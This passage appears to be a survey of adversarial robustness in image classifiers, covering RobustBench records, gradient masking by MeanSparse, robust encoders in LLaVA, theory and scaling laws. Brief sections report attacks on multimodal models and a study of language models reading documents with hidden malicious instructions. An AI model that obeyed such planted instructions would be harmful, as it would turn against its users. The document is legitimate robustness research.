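*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets three conditions for a defence to enter its ranking. The defence must have gradients with respect to the image that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. The researchers set these conditions because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a mathematical guarantee.

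The ban on randomness excludes "Ensemble everything everywhere" and "The Odds are Odd", which both add noise to the image. The ban on optimisation loops excludes defences that repair each image by a step-by-step search before classifying it. Croce and colleagues argue that without these defences, a standard attack measures robustness accurately enough in most cases, so nobody has to design a new attack for each entry. However, the ranking can't show whether any random or iterative defence works better than adversarial training.

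Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, partly to stop people from tuning defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it, even if its AutoAttack score is higher.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

At ε = 8/255, RobustBench shows the following record holders for CIFAR-10. (In a WideResNet's name, the first number gives the layers and the second the width.)

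| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Added training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
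| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Of the images that each model classifies correctly before an attack, the share that an attacker can make it misclassify fell from 49% in 2018 to 21% in 2024.

A late-2020 version of RobustBench listed the first three networks in the table at 44.04%, 59.53% and 65.87%. The figures are the same more than five years later, so nobody has submitted an attack that does better against these networks. This makes the upward trend much more credible than the claims for the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

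Some entries differ in only one respect, which helps to show what drove the increase. In October 2020, one team's WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% when trained with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. The same team's smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with extra photographs, about three points less than the larger network. Without extra photographs, the WideResNet-70-16 scored only 0.3 points higher than a WideResNet-34-20. A larger network seems to help mainly when there is more training data.

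The small gain in 2021 came from a change in data augmentation, which means cropping, mixing or otherwise varying the training pictures. After that, researchers turned to synthetic images from diffusion models, a type of image generator. RobustBench doesn't count these as extra data. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.10% in 2021, and the same design reached 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million images from a better generator. The modified network that set the 2023 record added another 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error for a test on 10,000 images.

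In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues attribute the 2024 record to several changes: more realistic synthetic images, six times as many of them, a slightly larger network, and training for 10,000 passes over the data instead of 2,000.

Models trained without added images have barely improved since 2020. Among the entries for which RobustBench mentions neither extra photographs nor synthetic images, the best score was 57.14% in October 2020 and is 58.09% now. Better training methods and larger networks had raised that figure by 13 points between 2018 and 2020. The overall record has risen by almost eight points since 2020, nearly all of it due to added images and the larger networks and longer training that they make worthwhile.

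In 2025, Wu and colleagues presented a vision transformer that exceeds the listed record, with a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of their tables) and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. RobustBench doesn't list it. *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

The transformer design explains part of this result. After 2,000 training passes with 50 million synthetic images, Wu and colleagues' large transformer scored 72.17%, while the WideResNet-70-16 scored 70.69% with the same images. Extending the transformer's training to 10,000 passes added 2.8 points, compared with 1.48 points from the change of design.

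They also varied the share of synthetic images in a smaller transformer's training data and tested the model with 40 steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 56.85% when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, 73.77% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.56% with only synthetic images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to about 94%, so the small transformer had been short of data.

RobustBench includes one network with ordinary training for comparison. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, about a percentage point higher than the record holder's, but its robust accuracy is 0.0%.

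### A model that leads only under AutoAttack

If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone, a different model would be first. MeanSparse is a component that developers add to a network after adversarial training. It replaces any value inside the network that is close to its average with that average. The idea is that these small deviations contribute little to a correct answer, but an attacker can exploit them.

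The replacement also hides gradients, because while a value stays close to its average, slight changes to the image have no effect on what the component passes on. An attack that gets around this with Athalye and colleagues' smooth approximation gave the figures in the last column, which come from the CIFAR-10 list and from RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100:

| Test and network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the fitted attack |
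| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the component seems to add between one and two points. Under the fitted attack, all three networks do slightly worse with it than without it, although two of the differences are close to the standard error of about half a point. The larger CIFAR-10 model drops from first place to second. By 2024 the yearly gains on this leaderboard were only two or three points, about as large as AutoAttack's error here.

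### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The record robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the image size and perturbation budget are the same. The best listed model, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%, while the best entry from 2020 had a robust accuracy of 36.88%. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% for their large transformer. The listed scores look stable too. A new attack in 2024 lowered the top listed model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

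On ImageNet, the leaderboard uses half the budget, 4/255. VanillaBench takes its robustness figures from AutoAttack and ranks a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse first, at 62.12%. On the CIFAR lists, AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the MeanSparse models by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar error here would put the true figure at 59% to 60%, about the same as the 59.6% that Wang and colleagues list for a Swin-L without MeanSparse.

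Wang and colleagues' own best model is far ahead of both, with 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% clean accuracy. It isn't among the 30 ImageNet models in VanillaBench, so the leaderboard's best result is about ten points below what researchers have achieved.

This model, from a family called AdvXL, has about a billion parameters, five times as many as the Swin-L. It trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no category labels, so the model learned to match each attacked picture to its caption. To save computation, most of the training used weaker attacks and pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A short stage with stronger attacks and full-size pictures followed. Training still took about twelve times as much computation as the previous best model. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the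 shortcuts.

On ImageNet, as on CIFAR-10, increasing model size helped more when there was more training data. With training only on the standard ImageNet images, replacing a large transformer with a "huge" one raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points. With 13 million additional images and longer training, the same replacement raised it by 2.2 points.

Changes to the training method can still improve robustness on ImageNet without new images or a larger network. Singh and colleagues began with a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that had a robust accuracy of 37.1%. Starting from a network that had already been trained in the ordinary way raised this to 41.6%, heavier data augmentation to 46.5%, and six times as many passes over the data to 48.6%.

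### Other budgets and other attacks

All these records use one small limit per dataset on how much the attacker may change the image, and robust accuracy falls quickly when that limit is raised. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. An attacker who uses a printed patch isn't bound by any of these limits.

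Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't ensure robustness to another, so a model can climb the leaderboard while becoming easier to attack in another way. Singh and colleagues trained their networks only against changes with a per-pixel limit. They also tested them with limits on the total change across the image, which let an attacker concentrate on a few pixels. In one of these tests, the small ConvNeXt at first classified only 8.8% of images correctly. Ordinary training before the robust training raised this to 18.9%. The heavier augmentation then lowered it to 14.9%, while raising the leaderboard score by almost five points.

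This trade-off was weaker in the much larger AdvXL model. Its accuracy in that test was 46.7%, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier model, even though it too was trained only against the per-pixel limit.

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate under some natural disturbances. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training helps on average across all the disturbances in the set, so fog is an exception, though an important one for cameras on cars.

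### The cost in clean accuracy

The ordinary network on RobustBench makes robustness look cheap, because the record holder's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points lower. But that network is far from the best ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of better ordinary models. One comparison uses the most accurate ordinary model on record for the dataset, and another uses an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The gaps are in percentage points:

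| Test | Robust models | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model, ten most robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

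The comparison with a similar design is the better estimate of the loss caused by adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary models are often newer and larger. For about half of the models, however, no figure had been published for exactly the same design, so VanillaBench used a closely related one. The ImageNet figure of 8.5 points is the most reliable, because each of the 30 comparisons there is between models of the same design.

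Whether the cost is shrinking depends on the dataset. For each year, VanillaBench averages the clean accuracy of that year's robust models and lists the best ordinary model up to then. Subtracting one from the other gives these gaps, again in percentage points:

| Year | CIFAR-10, average robust model | Gap | ImageNet, average robust model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 6.4 | – | – |
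| 2019 | 86.99% | 12.4 | 62.56% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 14.9 | 60.25% | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 11.1 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 12.0 | 72.64% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 6.3 | 75.88% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 8.1 | 77.35% | 13.7 |

On ImageNet, the gap has more than halved since 2020. The AdvXL model, which isn't in these averages, is only 7.1 points below the best ordinary model, so the improvement continues outside the leaderboard.

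The CIFAR-10 trend is less clear. The 2018 figure comes from one network, and the gap widened in 2019 mainly because ordinary classifiers rose from 93.57% to 99.37%. The apparent setback in 2024 also partly reflects which models are in the average. Three of that year's ten entries were trained without added images and have clean accuracies of 85% to 87%, while the other seven are above 92%.

Some developers reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One such combination has the smallest gap on the main CIFAR-10 list, 4.3 points, but its robust accuracy is 68.06%, more than five points below the record.

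### Robust encoders inside multimodal models

Many vision models now in use answer questions about pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. These multimodal models usually include a vision encoder that someone else trained, often CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. If an encoder's robustness carried over to the whole model, developers could protect the model by swapping in a robust encoder.

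Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this by building versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders. They attacked each version with full access to its weights, changing only the picture. The versions had to write captions for two sets of pictures and answer questions about four others, with 500 pictures from each set. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions that people wrote and can exceed 100. The question score is the percentage of correct answers. These are the averages without an attack and under their strongest attack at ε = 8/255:

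| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ordinary training | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE, a version of CLIP retrained on attacked images | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Transformer, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL, adversarial training on web pictures, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
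| AdvXL, adversarial training on web pictures only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The transformer trained only on ImageNet is the closest to a typical leaderboard model, and little of its robustness carries over. It does even worse than FARE under attack, and its clean scores are also poor. The encoders adversarially trained on captioned web pictures keep much more, but still lose about half their question score and more than half their caption score.

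The last stage of AdvXL's training, on ImageNet, improves its classification on the leaderboard but makes it a worse encoder for LLaVA. The version without that stage does better in every column, even though it is a smaller network. The difference is especially large for questions about text in pictures. Without any attack, the version with the ImageNet stage answers 22.6% of these correctly, the version without it 39.0%, and ordinary CLIP 42.9%.

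Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the multimodal model itself. This failed when they started from ordinary CLIP. The captioning score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under attack were zero. When they started from the best AdvXL encoder of the same size as CLIP, the training raised the question-answering score under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered the score without an attack by 2.5 points.

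Adding random noise to each picture before giving it to the model took much less compute. It raised the version with ordinary CLIP to about the level of the robust ones, even against an attacker who averaged over the noise. But Malik and colleagues say the noise doesn't protect against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and they recommend it only as a black-box defence. RobustBench bans randomness to keep out defences with this weakness.

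Few products seem to be built on the models in these rankings. Most entries sort tiny pictures into ten or a hundred categories, which is of little use outside research. A company that wanted to train a large encoder the same way would have to pay for much more computation and accept lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. LLaVA, for example, uses ordinary CLIP. The rise from 44% to almost 75% shows that models can become more robust when researchers train for it, but a new model with ordinary training does not automatically gain any of that robustness.

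## Theory and scaling studies

Theory gives little reason to expect vision models to become more robust when developers train them only for accuracy. Three papers from 2018 and 2019, which share several authors, offer different explanations: accurate classifiers rely on fragile patterns, robustness can conflict with accuracy, and robust learning needs more data.

### Predictive but fragile features

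Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. A feature, in their terms, is any number $f(x)$ computed from an image $x$. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the most harmful permitted change $\delta$:

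$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Ordinary training rewards any feature that meets the first condition, whether or not it meets the second.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, and picked another label at random, say "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label. A new classifier trained only on such pictures got 63.3% of the normal test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder variant, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so the visible content of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on these pictures still got 43.7% right, so it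 must have learned from the small alterations.

In the reverse experiment, they took an unrelated picture for each original and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The adjusted picture kept mainly those features of the original that this network uses. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy and some robustness. When an ordinary network guided the adjustment instead, the classifier had almost no robustness.

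Other researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information about the new label leaks into the random variant, which explains a small part of its accuracy. This leak doesn't explain the fixed-label variant, where visible information lowers accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a classifier can't learn anything useful, so fragile features are not the only source of vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics replicated and largely extended the findings.

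*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general, and proposes measuring their usefulness across several training methods instead of only the labelled classification that Ilyas and colleagues studied. This matters for newer models because many of them learn from captions or unlabelled pictures. If a fragile feature helps only in labelled classification, a model trained differently should be less likely to learn it. That effect would come from the training method, so higher accuracy alone would not produce it.

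### The trade-off with accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

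With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average and neglect the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so that it has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the attack can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack.

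Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the upper bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 arises because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct therefore looks the same as an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is misleading, so the classifier can't get both right. Strong features are correct in 95% of attacked inputs and misleading in 5% of unaltered ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. More training data doesn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the probabilities exactly.

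*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that very similar pictures from different classes are rare in real image collections, and that the test sets it examined contain none. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on those sets, and the paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification. The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary ImageNet models has been shrinking, which supports this conclusion because a gap intrinsic to the task would not shrink.

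The two sides disagree more about which classifiers can exist than about what ordinary training produces. Ilyas and colleagues describe tasks in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues likewise say that leading models may depend on fragile features even if a better solution is available.

### The need for more data

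Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but is harder to learn. Each example is its class's typical pattern, $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, plus random noise. They choose the noise level so that a single labelled example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy needs many more, at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), where $d$ is the number of values in the input.

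To see why, suppose the pattern has 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner averages its training examples to estimate the pattern, then classifies a new input by checking whether it matches the estimate or its negative. The attacker may change each value by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% |
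| 4 | Over 99.9% | About 29% |
| 9 | Over 99.9% | About 99% |

An estimate from one example is mostly noise. On unaltered inputs, the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 values, but an attacker can push every value in the direction the faulty estimate responds to. Averaging more examples removes the noise and therefore most of the attacker's advantage.

Newer models usually train on more images, which might fix a shortage of data. In this toy task, ordinary training produces a robust model once it has enough examples, but real models have not become robust this way. The ordinary CLIP encoder in LLaVA was trained on a vast collection of captioned images, yet Malik and colleagues' attack left the model with no correct answers. The leaderboards show that more data does help adversarial training, so the theory describes robust training better than it predicts the behaviour of ordinary models.

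### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far larger networks and more data can take adversarial training. They carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came in seven grades of realism, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when synthetic pictures match real ones statistically. To the results they fitted

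$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The loss $L$ combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the training images are. They are 9.89 and 0.48 for perfect synthetic data, and about 7.5 and 0.56 for the best generator in the study. Since $E$ doesn't shrink with model size or data, it limits the robust accuracy that scaling can reach. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with the linear formula $1.2575-0.7496L$.

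Their best network, which holds the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench, has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images. The formula gives it a loss of $0.059+0.075+0.561=0.695$ and a robust accuracy of 73.7%. AutoAttack measured 73.71%. (The match is slightly lucky, because the law describes accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher.)

Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, roughly nine times as many per step as ordinary training. The fitted constants then imply these robust accuracies for the best split between network size and data:

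| Operations | Best generator in the study | Perfect synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. Running that many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

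The lower rows are long extrapolations, because the largest run used little more than 10²¹ operations. The ceiling also depends on the chosen formula: a second version of the law, which fits the least realistic images better, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48 and a ceiling closer to 87%. The constants describe WideResNets trained with one method. A vision transformer has since reached almost 75%, and a better method could change the whole curve. It is more certain that scaling up the present method takes a great deal of compute to gain a few points.

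The law also showed that the previous record networks were too large for the amount of data they saw. With the same computation, a network less than a third the size of one of them scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, because it trained on more images. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning is limited by a lack of data.

### Pictures that no longer show their original class

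A ceiling below 100% might mean that the networks are inadequate or that the test is partly unfair. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. The people averaged about 64% correct, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%.

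The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed a recognisable object. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer for 39% of the invalid pictures, for instance because a horse now looked like a dog. Such pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since people no longer read them correctly. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

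The human figure of 90.46% is an upper estimate of human robustness, because the attack was fitted to the network and not to the people. It therefore does not confirm the 90% ceiling in the scaling law. Attacking a more robust network would also produce different pictures, perhaps with more invalid ones. The three participants all knew the project, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so the figure may be quite different for other people or other pictures.

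Attacks on very robust networks tend to change what a picture shows, so standard scores may understate the lead of the most robust models. This mainly affects comparisons between versions at the top of the leaderboard. It can't explain why an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, because attacks on ordinary networks usually look like faint noise.

### Does longer reasoning help?

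Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer made them harder to attack through text, without any adversarial training. In many of their tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

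The image experiment is much weaker evidence. Zaremba and colleagues asked o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, to classify pictures using a list of possible labels in the prompt. One set, Attack-Bard, contains 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255, using surrogate models, to fool Google's Bard chatbot. These pictures had also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. With more reasoning, o1-v did better on the altered pictures, but it also did better on the unaltered versions, so some of the gain may be ordinary improvement in recognising pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack success rate at 46% initially and 39% with the most reasoning shown. The attack was also transferred from other models rather than fitted to o1-v.

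McDonald and colleagues then tested other models on the same pictures, both with and without a written description and reasoning before the answer. FARE-LLaVA uses the retrained FARE encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training at every main stage.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
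| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The two large models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so scores are not comparable across the two groups. For the three ordinary models, reasoning helped at most about half as much on attacked pictures as on unaltered ones. For the two robust models, it helped equally on both. With only 200 pictures, each difference is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent. It also appeared in InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, which gained substantially from more reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues made its vision encoder robust.

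One of their examples suggests that this is because reasoning can't recover information the encoder has already lost. LLaVA-1.5 described an attacked picture of a water bird as an abstract image of a person swimming. When they gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot.

They also attacked the LLaVA models with full access and a large perturbation budget of 64/255. They lengthened the prompt rather than the reasoning, repeating up to five times a sentence that stated what the picture really showed. This raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the robust model, Delta2-LLaVA, from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. Even so, an attacker can usually run a few dozen more steps.

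Even for text, the benefit of more reasoning depends on what the attacker can see. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested openly available language models on documents containing hidden malicious instructions. With more reasoning, one model's final answers ignored the instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%. But when they checked the reasoning instead of the final answers, another model's rate fell from about 90% to below 20%, because unwanted content has more chances to appear in a longer text.

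### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given picture can alter the model's answer. Some methods compute the range of values that each layer can take and follow it through the network, which is too expensive for large models. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The program makes many copies of the picture with random noise, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. That label can't change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

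$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share, $p_2$ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

If $\sigma=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shares are 90% and 10%, then $r$ is 0.32, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value can change by about 1.5/255, much less than the leaderboard's 8/255.

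Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that users can easily expect too much of this guarantee. A certificate shows that the label is stable, but not that it is correct, so if an attacker has already altered the picture, the program may certify the wrong label. They give the example of a useless classifier that would certify every picture because it always returns the same label, with a fixed share of 75%. Certificates also cover only one kind of change, so a guarantee about pixel values typically leaves out rotation. An attacker who sees a certificate can also use it to rule out places to search.

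This is a sound objection to treating certificates as security for a model in use, where nobody knows the correct label. It is weaker for a laboratory comparison, where the tester has a labelled test set and can measure the share of pictures that the model both classifies correctly and certifies. That share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no later attack can reduce it. But the bound applies to the smoothed classifier, so certifying two versions this way gives little information about how they perform without the added noise.

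### Robust models as surrogates

Making one model more robust may help attackers against others. In December 2025, *Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network designs. It computed attacks with a budget of 16/255 on four small designs and ran the altered pictures on eight larger ones. The target models' average accuracies were:

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
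| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Changing the surrogate made a difference of about six points for ordinary targets and 35 points for robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' theory may explain this gap. Attacks transfer when two models rely on the same features, and adversarial training leaves models with fewer features to use, so they are more likely to share them. Some of the similarity may also be an artifact of the experiment, because all the robust models were trained with the same fast method.

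The robust targets did better than the ordinary ones under attacks from ordinary surrogates (48% versus 33%) but worse under attacks from robust surrogates (13% versus 27%).

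## Laboratory comparisons of model families

Newer models could have become somewhat harder to fool even without adversarial training. Researchers can check this by running the same protocol on many models that developers released for their accuracy. Whether the newer models test as more robust depends heavily on whether the researchers computed the attack separately for each model.

### Classifiers from 2018 to 2024

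*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su and colleagues, 2018) compared the adversarial robustness of 18 ImageNet classifiers. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first such comparison.

To isolate the effect of a network's design, Tang and colleagues retrained 49 designs on ImageNet with closely matched settings. They then ran nine attacks at three perturbation sizes. Nearly all the attacks were white-box, so they were fitted to each network. The main score is the share of a network's correctly classified images that it still classifies correctly under every attack.

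In most families, the larger networks were more robust. The clearest exception was EfficientNet, whose larger networks were easier to attack under a per-pixel limit, though harder under limits on the total change. Larger EfficientNets also take larger images (224 pixels wide for the first in the series and 240 for the second), and Tang and colleagues suspect that image size is the cause. When they varied only the image size in a separate experiment, robustness was again lower with larger images. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic, since a larger image gives the attacker more values to change.

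Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. A wide ResNet and RepVGG-B3 had almost the same clean accuracy and number of parameters, but the ResNet classified 9.6% of images correctly under all the attacks, compared with 4.1% for RepVGG-B3.

One pair of results comes close to a comparison of versions. Tang and colleagues trained the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, once with their common settings and once with a newer recipe that other researchers had tuned for such networks:

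| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Survive at 0.5/255 | Survive at 2/255 | Survive at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common settings | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Tuned for transformers | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 0% |

The tuned recipe raised clean accuracy by 8.5 points over the common settings, but a smaller share of the correctly classified images stayed correct under attack. Even at the smallest perturbation budget, robust accuracy did not improve. It was 14.8% of all test images with the common settings and 14.0% with the tuned recipe.

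At a perturbation size of 2/255, half the ImageNet leaderboard's limit, the attacks broke both versions on practically every image. Ordinary models differ measurably only when the attacker is very restricted or the attack is weak, and their order can change even within that range. For example, the transformer DeiT beat the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) plotted a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget for each of 55 models. They ran AutoAttack, refitted to each model, on 1,000 pictures and searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each picture.

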